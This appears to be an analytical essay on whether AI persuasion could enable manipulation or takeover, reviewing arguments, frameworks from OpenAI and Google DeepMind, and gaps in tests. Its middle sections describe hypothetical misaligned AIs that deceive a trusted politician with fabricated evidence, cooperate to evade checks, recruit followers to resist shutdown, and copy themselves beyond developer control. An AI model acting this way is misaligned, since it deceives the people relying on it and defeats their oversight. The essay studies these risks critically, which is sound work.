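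Kokotajlo thought that small improvements in persuasion could matter, such as one that made an ideology's messages spread 10% better. If each person who shares a message passes it to 10% more people, the audience in the 25th round of sharing is 1.1²⁵, or about 11, times as large as it would have been. The advantage compounds until no new people are willing to share the message, so a modest gain in skill can produce a large gain in reach. Larger movements would also have more money and data for improving their tools, so Kokotajlo expected fewer and more powerful ideologies. He worried that this would make society worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks of AI itself.

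*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* defends its scenario of an AI that works through human politicians against the objection that there is a roughly "efficient market for power". On this view, people notice when someone finds a new way to gain power and push back, so nobody can take over a society as suddenly as a hacker takes over a computer. The post replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte overcame such resistance. It answers the objection that they were lucky by arguing that an AI could wait for a crisis, help cause one, or back many politicians at once.

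Backing many politicians works well only if each has a reasonable chance of taking power. If 20 politicians each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each has a chance of one in 1,000, the figure is 2%, and the AI would need almost 700 politicians for a 50% chance. Their chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a stable government could defeat them all and exposing one could lead investigators to the rest. According to the post, most people with such ambitions fail, so its successful examples show only that a takeover is possible.

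### Audiences and rivals that resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us believe. Listeners compare a claim with what they already think and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier thinks evolution favoured this caution, because people who believed everything they heard would have been easy to exploit.

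A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that humans may be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in advanced mathematics, because persuading others probably helped our ancestors to reproduce, while skill in advanced mathematics did not. AI might then surpass us in mathematics long before it surpasses us in persuasion. The commenter was unsure of this because language models could already write persuasive arguments. AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversations, which weakens the argument further, although it has not shown the same advantage face to face.

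In an essay from early 2024, the philosopher Dan Williams used Mercier's work to argue that fears about AI disinformation in Western democracies were exaggerated. He argued that people reject claims that conflict with their beliefs, choose which sources to follow, and often drop a new belief if sources they trust don't confirm it. Publishing is easy, but competition for attention is severe, and Williams noted that the median YouTube video has about 40 views. A new source also has to earn a good reputation while its competitors try to destroy that reputation. He expected governments, large companies and established media to have better AI than the fringe groups that attack them.

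These are good reasons to doubt that an unknown propagandist could succeed just by writing better, but they apply less to someone who already has an audience. Williams thinks it is more reasonable to worry that established institutions will use AI to entrench their own views and drown out dissent. His argument also doesn't cover an AI assistant that misleads someone who has relied on it for years.

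Rivals can push back only against persuasion they notice. A party or an advertising campaign that reaches millions is hard to hide, but an AI's private advice to a minister might stay secret. Rivals also need comparable tools. If both sides have equally good AI, much of the advantage may cancel out, as it does when both campaigns in an election test their advertisements. The objection that rivals will push back is therefore weakest for an AI that works in private or is far ahead of every other system.

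How much each of these arguments matters depends on whom the AI has to persuade:

| Route to harm | People the persuader needs | Scarce factor |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to move mass opinion | Millions of voters or consumers | The attention of people who don't already agree |
| AI influences decision-makers | One person or a few with authority | Access to them and their trust |
| AI gathers human followers | Perhaps hundreds of committed people | Organisation, especially commitment and secrecy |

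### People who use AI to move mass opinion

A campaign that uses AI spends most of its money on finding listeners, so a larger audience would help it more than a better model would, unless the model can also attract that audience.

Clark quotes two predictions from the researchers who compared AI with expert human persuaders. AI persuasion could give people who are already powerful more influence, or, if it became cheap and widely available, it could help small charities, grassroots activists and public defenders compete with richer rivals. Public defenders would probably benefit more than activists, because a court has to hear their arguments, while activists must still find an audience.

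Better persuasion also changes more minds when the persuader has a larger audience. If AI made every message 50% more effective, an activist who used to change 100 minds would change 50 more, while a platform owner who used to change 100,000 would change 50,000 more. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the owner's extra 50,000 could decide an election. *Artificial Influence* warns that if machines came to hold most persuasive power, people's beliefs might depend heavily on the few who run those machines.

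Clark sees dangers in both obvious ways of allocating this power, and neither danger requires a model to be more intelligent than its owner. Leaving it to the market would make advertising much more effective, with harmful side effects, while reserving it for governments would give authoritarian ones another way to stay in power.

### AI that influences a few decision-makers

Audience size hardly matters if an AI needs to persuade only a president, a general or the head of a company. An AI that influenced one such person could also reach that person's audience through them.

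*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people misunderstand this risk because they picture a salesman. In the post's main example, a politician trusts an AI adviser because its advice has usually been right. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now tries to convince her, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. A think tank's report, a flood of emails from constituents and a remark by her chief of staff all seem to support this claim, but the AI has influenced or fabricated much of this evidence. When she asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives her only the weakest arguments.

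The post argues that a trusted AI could make a surprising falsehood believable, not that an AI could convince anybody that 1 + 1 = 3. It deliberately considers a bad case, in which AI systems outperform humans at all remote work, want to deceive people and cooperate with each other, and nobody has taken precautions.

Williams and this post both say that persuasion depends on trust. Williams thinks propagandists find it hard to win trust, whereas the post predicts that AI systems will win it through useful work. The caution that Mercier describes would protect the politician from an incompetent adviser, but might not protect against a competent one that hid its aims.

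Her chance of catching the AI depends partly on how often it lies. If she checks 2% of what it tells her and recognises every lie she checks, a single lie has a 98% chance of getting past her. The chance that 50 lies all get past her is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. An AI that had been honest for years and lied about one crucial decision would be very hard to catch. But the plot against the adviser needs several pieces of false or misleading evidence. Other people could check these, and the adviser has a strong motive to do so.

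The post predicts that such corrections will often fail, and cites the tobacco executives who kept claiming that smoking was safe. This is weak support, because the executives profited from the claim, and their companies' documents later showed that the industry had known of the dangers. The example is better evidence that people lie for money than that they can't give up a false belief. Rulers misled by a trusted adviser would be a more relevant comparison.

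A second AI could expose the first one's lies, but only if it had access to the evidence and the two were not cooperating. The post therefore recommends that governments use competing systems that can check each other, and that they don't give all copies of one system a large shared memory. It also suggests that politicians who distrust AI may lose out to rivals who trust it and so work faster. If so, caution would put politicians at a disadvantage even when it was justified.

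Intelligence probably matters more in persuading a president than in mass persuasion. A campaign can test messages on thousands of voters and keep the best, but there is only one president, and a clumsy attempt might end the relationship, so the persuader has to work out beforehand what the president will believe. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could simulate its target and test arguments on the simulation. Nobody has shown that an AI can simulate a particular politician well enough for this.

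Access is already growing. The post on misaligned AIs cites a January 2026 announcement by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network alongside Google's AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the most obvious targets, because they tend to expect good things from AI and their models write software that people use almost everywhere. Its claim that these executives would be easy to manipulate rests on the author's impression of their personalities. No experiment has tested whether an AI can change such a person's decisions over months of useful work.

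### AI that gathers human followers

An AI might need only a few hundred people to do physical work for it or resist its shutdown. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were willing, that would be 12,000 people. An AI with that audience already has plenty of reach, so its difficulty would be getting people to commit and act together.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that religions find it very hard to convert adults, but predicts that an AI would do better than a human cult leader, partly because it would be like a god that answers prayers. It also points to "AI psychosis", an informal term for cases where people develop delusions during long involvement with a chatbot. These cases show that chatbots can contribute to drastic changes in some people's lives, but not that an AI could choose whom to affect or get reliable work out of people in that state.

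Friendship might be a better basis for recruitment. Many cult members became attached to the group before accepting its beliefs, and a chatbot can offer something like friendship to millions of people at once. *Artificial Influence* reports that conversations with Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, averaged 23 turns per session, compared with 9 for text conversations between people. The figures come from a study by the company behind Xiaoice.

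Some people have already acted on an attachment to an AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He made his claims public after his supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave. Google had not designed the model to persuade him of this. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, but restored it for paying customers within days after users complained, many of whom were attached to it. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests. Users' attachment therefore delayed the model's withdrawal, but there was no sign that GPT-4o had organised the protests.

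People who talk privately to the same chatbot usually don't know each other, so an AI would have to bring them together. A third commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines small teams of skilled people who trust each other because they all trust the same AI. The commenter adds that young technical professionals, who would be the most useful recruits, seem less likely than others to become attached to an AI. If this personal observation is right, the people easiest to recruit would often not be the most useful.

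A larger group is also harder to keep secret. If each member has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of being exposed within the year. The developer could then retrain the AI or switch it off, unless it had copied itself to computers the developer did not control. An AI with money could avoid some of these difficulties by hiring people who did not know whom they worked for, which might achieve the same thing as persuading them.

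An AI would no longer need human helpers if machines could do all the work. Clark describes a discussion between the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems and robots could run mines, factories and power supplies without people. Cotra thinks this could happen within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%. Until then, an AI that gained power would depend on many people's cooperation, and it would lose that power if enough of them refused.

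### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, after the model's political messages were more persuasive than human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons.

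In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of April that year, persuasion is no longer a tracked category. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the abilities involved.
- The harm would be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
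- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not address each one. The last two look hardest to meet. Demagogues did enormous harm without AI, so mass persuasion is "net new" only if AI makes it much cheaper or available to different people. Opinions also tend to change slowly and can change back. Under these criteria, the argument that dangerous persuasion needs no superhuman ability becomes a reason to stop tracking it. But a takeover of government through persuasion could be severe and very hard to reverse.

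OpenAI also left persuasion off its second list, which covers risks that need more research. That list includes "long-range autonomy", which covers social engineering (tricking people) as part of something like a cyberattack. For persuasion in general, OpenAI said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

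OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation". This is one of the framework's four risk categories, and the examples given are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI set three levels of risk for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, and called its approach exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other categories, but does not yet do so for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better protection than testing beforehand.

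OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to an August 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 update when it assessed a new model. It is therefore unclear whether persuasion will return as a tracked category.

### Google DeepMind, the European Union and the international report

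In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 version, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

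The company tests for manipulation in experiments with human participants. It measures each person's attitude, then randomly assigns them to one of three groups. One group gets no AI, another talks to a model explicitly told to steer them, and the third talks to a model without that explicit instruction. The company then measures attitudes again and gives participants a decision with real stakes to see whether their behaviour has changed too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies this method to public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It distinguishes a model's efficacy (how much it changes people) from its propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques).

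The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess if they sign it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same four risks in a sample framework for developers. The code covers manipulation of large populations and of important decision-makers, whereas all of OpenAI's examples concern public opinion.

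The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, assesses evidence but sets no thresholds. It found that in experiments AI-generated content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that people were not yet widely using AI for manipulation in the real world. The report came out before the contest in which AI beat expert human persuaders in conversation, so its comparison with human writing may understate what current models can do. The contest did not measure how widely people use AI to manipulate others.

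### What the tests leave out

Google DeepMind's experiments measure effect per exposure, because the researchers recruit the audience. A model would not score higher if it gained another hundred million users or became much better at getting strangers to reply. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model could use its intelligence to reach more people.

Developers could test whether more capable models are better at reaching and organising people. To test reach, they could have models of different ability write invitations to a conversation, send them to randomly chosen people who had previously agreed to take part in research, and count the replies. To test organisation, they could ask each model to get volunteers who don't know each other to complete a task together. If more capable models did much better on either test, that would be evidence against the sceptics, even if the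 models' arguments were no more persuasive.

Measuring attitudes before and after an intervention also reveals little about trust that builds over months. Paid participants in a study of finance or health differ from a minister, who has staff, rivals and something to lose. Companies can't run randomised trials on presidents, but they could study officials or executives who already use AI advisers and check how often they notice a planted error.

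OpenAI prefers to monitor models after release, which can detect campaigns that reach real audiences but not those that use freely available models. A company is also poorly placed to police a slant that it introduced itself. European law gives this problem more attention. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach, and the code lists the number of users as a factor that can make a model riskier.

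The manipulation tests also focus mainly on people misusing a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places harmful manipulation under misuse, while its section on misalignment covers stealth, awareness of the model's own situation and the ability to do AI research. An AI that gained an official's trust for its own purposes would need abilities from both sections. A company that tested these abilities separately could find a model below every threshold and still not know whether it could gain an official's trust in this way.
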